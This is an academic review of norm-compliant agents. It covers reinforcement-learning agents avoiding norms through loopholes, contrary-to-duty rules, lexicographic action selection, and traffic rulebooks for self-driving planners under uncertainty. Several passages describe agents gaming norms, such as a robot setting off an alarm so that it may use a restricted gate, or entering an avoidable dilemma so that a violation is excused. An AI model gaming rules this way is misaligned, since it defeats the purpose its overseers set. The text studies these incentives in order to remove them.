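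Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call it norm avoidance when an agent follows the formal rules but uses a loophole to get around their purpose. Alcaraz gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly so that they could go outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. He also describes a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, but may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

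Logicians discussed related cases in the 1990s. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, imagine regulations for holiday cottages, which they discuss again in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*:

1. Fences are forbidden.
2. Any fence that an owner puts up anyway has to be white.
3. Cottages by the sea are allowed to have fences.

The third rule is an exception to the ban, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence breaks no rule. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation. An inland owner with a white fence complies with it but still violates the ban, and must pay any fine for that violation.

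Some logicians had proposed treating the rule about white fences as an exception to the ban on fences. Prakken and Sergot reject this because violating an obligation does not make it inapplicable. The mistake would also let an agent that counts violations put up a white fence anywhere without counting one. Distinguishing such rules from real exceptions closes this loophole, but an agent can still evade a norm by making a real exception apply. This is hard for the cottage owner, whose exception depends on being by the sea, but the robot only has to press a button.

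### When an agent is responsible for an exception

To detect norm avoidance, a learner needs to record more than violations. Alcaraz uses two signals for each norm $n$. $C$ is −1 when a step does not comply with the norm and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is −1 when an exception has defeated the norm and 0 otherwise. A violation is non-compliance with a norm that is still binding:

$$V=\min(0,\,C-D)$$

If the robot uses the gate while the alarm is silent, $C=-1$ and $D=0$, so $V=-1$. If the alarm is ringing, $C$ and $D$ are both −1, so $V=0$. An agent that learns only from $V$ cannot distinguish using the gate while the alarm is ringing from taking the detour, but $C$ still shows that the robot used the gate.

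Not every use of an exception is avoidance. In Alcaraz's definition, a step is norm-avoidant if the norm has been defeated, the step does not comply with it, and the agent lacks a good excuse. He allows two excuses:

- Something outside the agent defeated the norm, and no path to the agent's goal complies with it.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no alternative compliant path would have left the norm in force.

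Taken literally, Alcaraz's wording makes a step avoidant if either of these conditions fails. Driving on the pavement because the road is completely blocked would then be avoidant, but he considers it correct. His verdicts make sense only if meeting either condition is enough to excuse a step.

The agent learns who is responsible for an exception from a Q-function for defeat, $Q_D$. It is responsible if some other action would have had a better value:

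$$\exists x\in A(s):\;Q_D(s,x,n)>Q_D(s,a,n)$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$, and $a$ is the action the agent took. When the alarm is silent, the detour has a $Q_D$ of 0 and ringing the alarm has a $Q_D$ of −1, so a robot that rings the alarm is responsible. If a fire has already set off the alarm, every action has the same $Q_D$ and the robot is not responsible. The agent stores this status so it can connect the later use of the gate with the earlier decision to press the button.

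For $Q_D$, Alcaraz has the agent pass back the worst value of the signal on the path instead of the sum, because the signal repeats at every step while the norm remains defeated. If a fire had set off the alarm, summing would give a longer route a worse total than a shorter one, and a robot on the longer route would seem responsible for the alarm. He uses the same rule for violations by default, so ten violations count the same as one, but he suggests adding them up if they occur in sequence or if their duration matters.

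The definition does not depend on the agent's intent. If it did, a designer would have to find out why the robot rang the alarm, and the learned values do not contain a reason. But the definition is very strict when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose dust from the robot's wheels raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.001 to 0.0011 on one route. If the robot takes that route and the alarm rings, the robot is responsible, however good its reasons for going that way. A designer could allow a margin, but would then have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

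### Three remedies and six test cases

Alcaraz proposes three ways to choose actions, all of which compare Q-values in lexicographic order. The simplest, Lex, puts violations first, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, then reward:

$$Q_V\succ Q_{C\dagger}\succ Q_R$$

At the gate, ringing the alarm and taking the detour have equal $Q_V$. Ringing the alarm is worse on $Q_{C\dagger}$, so the robot takes the detour. In a real fire, the two options are also equal on $Q_{C\dagger}$, and the robot uses the gate because doing so has a higher reward.

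Lex-C adds two criteria before reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible ($Q_G$), and then to comply even with norms that others have defeated ($Q_C$):

$$Q_V\succ Q_{C\dagger}\succ Q_G\succ Q_C\succ Q_R$$

Lex-O uses the same order but replaces $Q_{C\dagger}$ with a more lenient version. This version excuses the agent if its earlier action was the best way to reach some goal with as few violations as possible, provided the agent did not expect to break any norm it had defeated. An agent that defeats a norm while doing something legitimate may then take advantage of the exception.

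Alcaraz compares these methods with a policy that maximises reward alone. His six cases come from three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent defeated the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that involves defeating the norm. Two of the eight combinations are impossible because the agent cannot defeat a norm that something else has already defeated.

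| Case | Highest reward | Correct behavior, according to Alcaraz | Remedies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no other route. | Drives on the pavement | Drives on the pavement | None |
| 2. The same, but there is a longer route. | Drives on the pavement | Takes the longer route | Lex |
| 3. An agent in a smart grid may buy extra energy only if it has used less than it needs from a shared pool. | Buys extra energy anyway | Uses what it needs and buys nothing | None |
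| 4. The same, but it can give some of its share to neighbours, which is a second goal. | Buys extra energy anyway | Shares, then buys energy | Lex, Lex-C |
| 5. A tram may speed only if it is late. | Waits for more passengers, then speeds | Leaves on time | None |
| 6. The same, but serving more passengers at a busy stop is a second goal. | Speeds without being late | Waits, then shortens its next stop | None |

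The policy that maximises reward is correct in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When a method ranked two paths equally, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, so ties do not inflate the scores.

The scores are still weak evidence. Alcaraz and his co-authors designed both the cases and the standard of correctness, and the outcome of every action in the cases is certain. The difference between scores of five and six depends on one verdict, about the agent that shares its energy. Alcaraz accepts that some people may disagree with this verdict, and he recommends Lex-C to those who do.

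The baseline is also easy to beat. In cases 3, 4 and 6, the policy that maximises reward breaks the norm because nothing in its objective discourages violations. A more informative comparison would be an agent that minimises violations first and then maximises reward. It would not break the norms outright, but would still have a reason to use less energy than it needs in case 3 and to make itself late in case 5.

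Whether an action evades a norm also depends on which goals the designer lists. In cases 5 and 6, a tram waits longer to pick up more passengers. The wait is a trick to get permission to speed in case 5, but it is legitimate in case 6 because the designer has made serving those passengers a goal. Lex is easier to use because it needs no list of goals, but it cannot account for a legitimate reason for defeating a norm.

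Lex-C and Lex-O may also be too reluctant to use exceptions. Both rank compliance with a defeated norm above reward, so the medicine robot takes the detour even in a real fire, as long as the detour gets it to the ward. If the hospital opened the gate in emergencies so that medicine would arrive faster, the detour defeats the purpose of the exception. Similarly, an owner by the sea does not have to try to manage without a fence. By contrast, a car on a blocked road should take another route if it can, and drive on the pavement only as a last resort. Alcaraz thinks that a computational method cannot easily tell these kinds of exception apart without more expert knowledge.

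Groups of agents can get around all three remedies. If one robot rings the alarm and another uses the gate, the second robot is not responsible for the exception. Alcaraz leaves this kind of collaborative avoidance to future work.

### Entering a dilemma to be excused

An agent can also benefit from a violation that shows up in the record, if the scoring rule excuses it. Suppose the medicine robot can take a shortcut that ends at a junction where it must either block a fire exit or enter the restricted corridor. Once it is there, it cannot avoid a violation. The rewards are again invented:

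| Route | Reward | All violations | Violations avoidable when they happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Long way | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot minimises all violations before it considers reward, it takes the long route. If it minimises only the avoidable ones, the routes tie and it takes the shortcut. The second rule gives the robot a reason to go to the junction, which it could have avoided, even though excusing an agent for failing to do the impossible may seem fair.

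Different rules for counting therefore create different incentives:

| What the agent minimises before considering reward | Gate, alarm silent | Gate, real fire | Shortcut or long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | Rings the alarm | Uses the gate | Long way |
| Violations avoidable when they happen | Rings the alarm | Uses the gate | Shortcut |
| All non-compliance, even with defeated norms | Detour | Detour | Long way |
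| Violations, then non-compliance with norms it defeated (Lex) | Detour | Uses the gate | Long way |

An agent has an incentive to cause exceptions if non-compliance is ignored whenever an exception holds, and to get into dilemmas if violations are ignored once they become unavoidable. Counting every violation removes only the second incentive. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner counts them all, because it penalizes the agent for every suspension whether or not the agent had an alternative. When violations are weighted, however, the robot may still take the shortcut as an ordinary trade-off, and here it does so if the violation's weight is below 4.

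The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a set of rules is consistent if people can obey them all in some possible world. The rules may still conflict in the actual world, and each duty remains a duty when they do. Marcus concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to minimize such conflicts. A planner that counts every violation over a whole run has a similar reason to avoid the junction.

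Alan Donagan held that under a sound moral theory, innocent people never face moral dilemmas, but people can create dilemmas for themselves by doing wrong. For example, someone who makes two incompatible promises must break one. Donagan does not consider this a flaw in the rule about promises, because the person should not have made both. On this view, the robot's main fault is taking the shortcut.

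A designer can follow this idea and excuse unavoidable violations without creating a bad incentive. Let $N^*(s)$ be the lowest expected number of future violations from state $s$, and $N^*(s,a)$ the lowest expected number if the agent takes action $a$ first. The agent is charged for each action by how much it raises this number:

$$b(s,a)=N^*(s,a)-N^*(s)$$

The shortcut has a charge of 1 when the robot chooses it, because it raises the lowest possible number of violations from 0 to 1. The less bad action at the junction has no charge. If the shortcut led to a dilemma only one time in ten, its charge would be 0.1 whether or not the robot ended up in one. A robot that took the best available route and reached a dilemma through bad luck would have no charge.

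In a run that ends, the expected charges under a policy $\pi$ add up to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t b(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of violations}]-N^*(s_0)$$

because the lowest expected number after one step is the starting point for the next, and these terms cancel. The last term is the same for every policy, so this method ranks policies exactly as counting every violation does. Alcaraz's definition of responsibility compares actions in much the same way, but for exceptions instead of violations. The difficulty in both cases is that the agent needs good estimates of what would have happened if it had acted differently.

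### Supervisors that judge one state at a time

An agent can run into avoidable dilemmas even without an incentive to. This can happen with the original normative supervisor, which compares only the actions available in the current state. Neufeld calls the actions the supervisor allows "normatively optimal" even in a dilemma, where they are only the least bad.

Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that plans its route without considering the norms. The route leads down a one-way street to a private road that the car may not enter. The supervisor allows the car onto the one-way street because driving down it is legal. At the end, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. The supervisor can compare these two violations, but it cannot undo the turn into the one-way street. Because the car plans only for its task and the supervisor intervenes too late, the result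 is the same as if the supervisor had deliberately excused unavoidable violations.

This also happened in experiments with Pac-Man. Neufeld reports that an agent forbidden to eat ghosts still ate some under the supervisor, but only in states where no available action complied. In a smaller version of the game, adding the supervisor also sharply reduced scores and the share of games won, because the agent had learned to play without the restrictions. Training the agent with a penalty for violations and keeping the supervisor on during play reduced unavoidable violations and improved results in the game.

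A person reviewing the supervisor's records could miss the problem. For each violation, the supervisor can store a formal description of the situation and the norms, the possible actions, and which of those actions violated the norms least. The self-driving car's record would show that, at the end of the one-way street, it chose one of the actions that violated the norms least. To find the avoidable mistake, the reviewer would also need to know that the car could have taken another street.

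## Traffic rules as a practical test

Road traffic is a natural place to test these methods because the rules are already law, differ greatly in seriousness, and conflict on ordinary trips. When a van breaks down beside a solid line, the driver behind it has to cross the line or stay put. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80, and where either obeying the limit or matching the traffic may raise the risk of an accident. The best choice also depends on what other road users will do, which is uncertain. Many driving planners handle conflicts between rules but replace this uncertainty with a single prediction.

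### Rules as scores in a partial order

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a format for driving rules that was used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function $r$ that scores how badly a complete course of events, including everyone else's movements, violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For collisions with people, the paper suggests using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when a crash is unavoidable. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, it suggests either the time above the limit or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Five seconds above the limit with a peak of 50 km/h then scores 5 or 25, and two seconds with a peak of 60 km/h scores 2 or 30, so the two measures rank these violations in opposite orders.

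A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority that may leave some pairs of rules unordered. A course of events $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y)\text{, there is some } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

where $r'>r$ means that $r'$ has higher priority. Anything that $x$ does worse must come with something more important that it does better. If the rules form a single line, this is the lexicographic order.

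Censi and colleagues apply the definition to a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

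Not getting blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, and neither outranks the other. Under this ordering, trajectory a is the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c are not comparable, since b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and no higher-priority rule separates them. b and d are not comparable for the same reason.

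Incomparable trajectories are not tied. If b were tied with both c and d, c and d would be tied with each other, but c is better than d. No single score can represent this ordering, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. The rulebook excludes a and d and leaves the choice between b and c to the manufacturer, so two cars that follow the same regulation may behave differently behind the same obstacle.

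A designer can resolve this by adding a priority. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order is b, c, d, a, and if clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had, so a regulator could publish a partial rulebook and let manufacturers complete it. Adding a new rule is guaranteed to preserve those preferences only if the rule goes at the bottom of the priority order.

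Rules can also have equal rank, which lets a designer combine them into a weighted sum. In one example, a car has to change lanes near an intersection, and the weight on sharp turning determines where it does so. Equal rank therefore brings back the exchange rates between rules that a ranking avoids, but leaving two rules unordered does not.

Another experiment shows how the choice of ranking can affect the outcome. The planner received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planned trajectory swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused,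 the car stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

The rulebook ranks completed sequences of events and does not use probabilities. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the 2019 paper, describes it as limited to judging behaviour after the fact.

### Turning a ranking into a trajectory

Censi and colleagues leave planning to minimum-violation methods such as the one Reyes Castro and colleagues tried on a golf cart. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also uses a rulebook to rank individual trajectories, so likelihoods do not affect its ranking either. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks trajectories only by which rules they keep. A trajectory that keeps them all ranks first, one that breaks only the least important rule ranks second, and so on, so three rules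 give eight ranks. The paper leaves predictions of other road users' movements to possible extensions.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, also take into account how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. They round each violation to one of a few levels and write the levels one after another as a binary number, with the most important rule first. Comparing two of these numbers is then the same as comparing the levels in lexicographic order. In their example, a car has to pass a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision takes one binary digit, making progress takes three, and returning to the lane takes two:

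| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane violation | Binary number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

Rounding makes the first three trajectories tie on progress, so the choice between them depends on the lane rule. With exact numbers, the third would win because it makes slightly more progress, and the car would never return to its lane. Rounding resembles slack, except that whether two costs tie depends on where the levels begin. In the example, progress costs from 5 up to 7 share a level, so 5.0 and 6.9 tie while 6.9 and 7.1 do not.

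The binary number also gives each rule a weight that outranks all lower rules combined on any road. Ordinary weights cannot do this when violations vary continuously. But like the weights Kasenberg and colleagues considered, the binary weights can fail to reproduce the ranking when outcomes are uncertain. If a planner minimised the expected score, a 10% chance of a collision would add only 3.2 points, and the car would accept that risk to gain one level of progress, which is worth 4 points. Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by planning for a single future, in which every other vehicle keeps its current velocity.

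Halder and colleagues' full planner has 12 ranked rules. Staying within the car's physical limits comes first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances. Passenger comfort and the schedule come last. The first two rules have only two levels, kept and broken, and the other ten have 32 each, so the score is a 52-digit binary number. Because the collision rule has only two levels, it scores a gentle crash and a violent one the same, unlike the kinetic-energy rule. Halder and colleagues note that a designer could choose other levels.

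To find a trajectory, the planner draws up to 1,000 random sequences of steering and acceleration, shifts its plan towards those with low scores, and repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, this took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method of optimising one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, because the random samples often failed to match the results for higher-ranked rules. Where it succeeded, the two methods found almost equally good trajectories. However, 0.38 seconds is nearly twice the planner's time step of 0.2 seconds, which is too slow for a car on the road.

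In one scenario, the car is turning left at a busy intersection. It moves aside for an ambulance and then starts to cross, but another driver who had shown no sign of moving cuts in, and the car has to brake hard. Constant-velocity prediction can't anticipate this. The car replans in time, but a planner that allowed for a small chance of the other driver moving might have approached more slowly.

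The car's behavior also depended on how violations were measured. When Halder and colleagues scored violations by timing alone, the car made way for the ambulance, drove off the road and did not come back. A margin that records only the worst moment has a related weakness, because once the car is outside its lane, the worst moment may be the present one, and turning back sooner does not improve the score. They therefore propose a measure that combines distance and time, and the car returned quickly when they used it.

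Because the planner looks only three seconds ahead, it can bring the car to a point where a violation is unavoidable. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car that starts overtaking a long truck shortly before a sign that prohibits overtaking. Every short plan complies until the car is near the sign, and by then it has too little room to finish overtaking or drop back. The supervised car that turned into a one-way street with no legal exit made the same mistake. The paper uses reinforcement learning with ranked rules so that the car can return to its lane well before the sign. The problem arises even if the truck's speed is known exactly, so it does not come from chance.

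Other work aims to solve the ranked problem faster or more generally. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses gradients for rulebooks whose rules are ranked in a single order, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adapts rulebooks to real-time control. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) searches with a partial order and uses the same definition of "at least as good" for completed outcomes.

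### Pedestrians who may step out

To use a rulebook before the outcome is known, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure $\rho_r$ and an acceptable limit $\ell_r$. The score of a planned trajectory $\tau$ is the amount by which its risk exceeds the limit:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho_r(\tau)-\ell_r,\;0\}$$

All trajectories within the limit tie on that rule, so less important rules can be used to rank them. If none is within the limit, the one that exceeds it least ranks highest on that rule. The medicine robot can therefore use a rulebook to decide what to do even though its limits of 0.0005 expected collisions and two minutes of lateness are incompatible. If collisions rank first and the robot has to settle on one route, it waits and exceeds the lateness limit by three minutes.

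In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. Some may step into the road, and they are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they may think it is giving way. The collision rule uses the square of the impact speed:

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision violation if they do | Expected collision violation | Other violations |
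|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | lane keeping 1 |

Collisions rank above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. These last two are not comparable. If the limit for leaving the lane is zero, the choice depends on how the designer measures the risk of a collision:

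| Risk measure for collisions | Limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violation | 0 | Brake hard |
| Value at risk, setting aside the worst 0.1% | 0 | Keep speed |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow gently |

The last choice is hard to defend. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely and raises the expected violation almost eightfold, but a worst-case measure favours it because the measure depends only on impact speed, which is lower, and not on probability. If the limit for leaving the lane is changed to 1 metre, moving over is best or tied for best in every row. That option looks so good partly because the collision rule covers only pedestrians. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

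The example compares fixed trajectories, so a car that keeps its speed never brakes, even after someone steps out. A car following an MDP policy could keep its speed while the road is clear and brake when a pedestrian appears, so the figures overstate the harm such a car would cause.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies the same scores to a car merging between two others on a highway. In order of priority, the rules concern collisions, hard braking by the car behind, a three-second gap and comfort. To represent uncertainty, a simulator samples drivers who respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all, and calculates the CVaR of each of the first three rules over this sample. Eight numbers describe the merging car's path, which again does not change in response to the other drivers.

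The search divides the possible paths into boxes and simulates the path at the centre of each. If the risk can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between paths, the simulated value gives upper and lower bounds for the whole box, and the planner can discard boxes that cannot contain the best path. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer may be from the best one. This guarantee requires knowing $L$, which is not obvious for a complicated simulation. It also applies only to the sampled drivers and does not cover kinds of driver that the simulator leaves out.

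### Who bears the risk

A rule against collisions does not determine how to divide the risk when a car can reduce the danger to one person by increasing it for another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among all road users, in line with 20 recommendations from a European Commission expert group. Because the planner compares risks, its objective already includes uncertainty.

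What counts as fair depends on the ethical principle. Suppose a car has to pass a cyclist while another car approaches, and the numbers below, which are invented, give each person's risk of serious injury per million such manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave some room | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Leave a lot of room | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
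| Leave a lot of room at higher speed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A planner that protects its passenger passes close and puts most of the risk on the cyclist. One that minimises total risk leaves some room, but the cyclist still faces more than twice the risk of anyone else. One that minimises the highest individual risk leaves a lot of room. One that aims only for equal risk chooses the last manoeuvre, although everyone would be safer at the lower speed. Equality therefore makes sense only when combined with another principle.

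*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it minimises risk. In the table, the cyclist's perspective favours leaving a lot of room, while the passenger and the oncoming driver would both prefer the car to pass close. Most of the people involved would therefore choose the manoeuvre most dangerous for the cyclist. A ranking of rules does not show this conflict if its collision rule adds up the harm to everyone, so a designer who cares about it has to score each person, or each kind of road user, separately.

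### Whether people would accept the rankings

Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and consider almost all other priorities open for discussion. They want national or global regulations, written after a public debate, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability so that engineers do not have to. In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the company's engineers estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ordered groups. Even a dozen groups involve 66 pairwise priorities. The order may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, notes that progress may outrank keeping to the road's structure for an ambulance on duty, which may temporarily drive against traffic.

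A public debate also requires people to understand the rules. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret specifications in signal temporal logic, and reply that in practice experts write them or derive them from data. That is enough for building a car, but citizens asked to approve a ranking would need a version in ordinary language.

Wongpiromsarn takes the rules for the pedestrian example from earlier work with preference data and reports that this work found people disagree about the best way to drive. If so, no complete ranking can match everyone's judgment, and a vote may not produce a complete ranking either. Suppose a third of people rank keeping speed first, then braking, then moving over. Another third rank braking first, then moving over, then keeping speed, and the rest rank moving over first, then keeping speed, then braking. Two thirds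 then prefer keeping speed to braking, two thirds prefer braking to moving over, and two thirds prefer moving over to keeping speed. No rulebook could produce these majority preferences, because a rulebook never ranks options in a circle, even though each group's own preferences could come from one.

However, people who disagree about how to drive may still rank the rules the same way. In the pedestrian example, the same ranking led to three different choices when only the risk measure and the limit changed. Two people may both put pedestrians first but disagree about whether to brake, because one thinks a child is more likely to run into the road. A survey about rankings would have to tell people the probabilities or ask them to compare outcomes that are certain.
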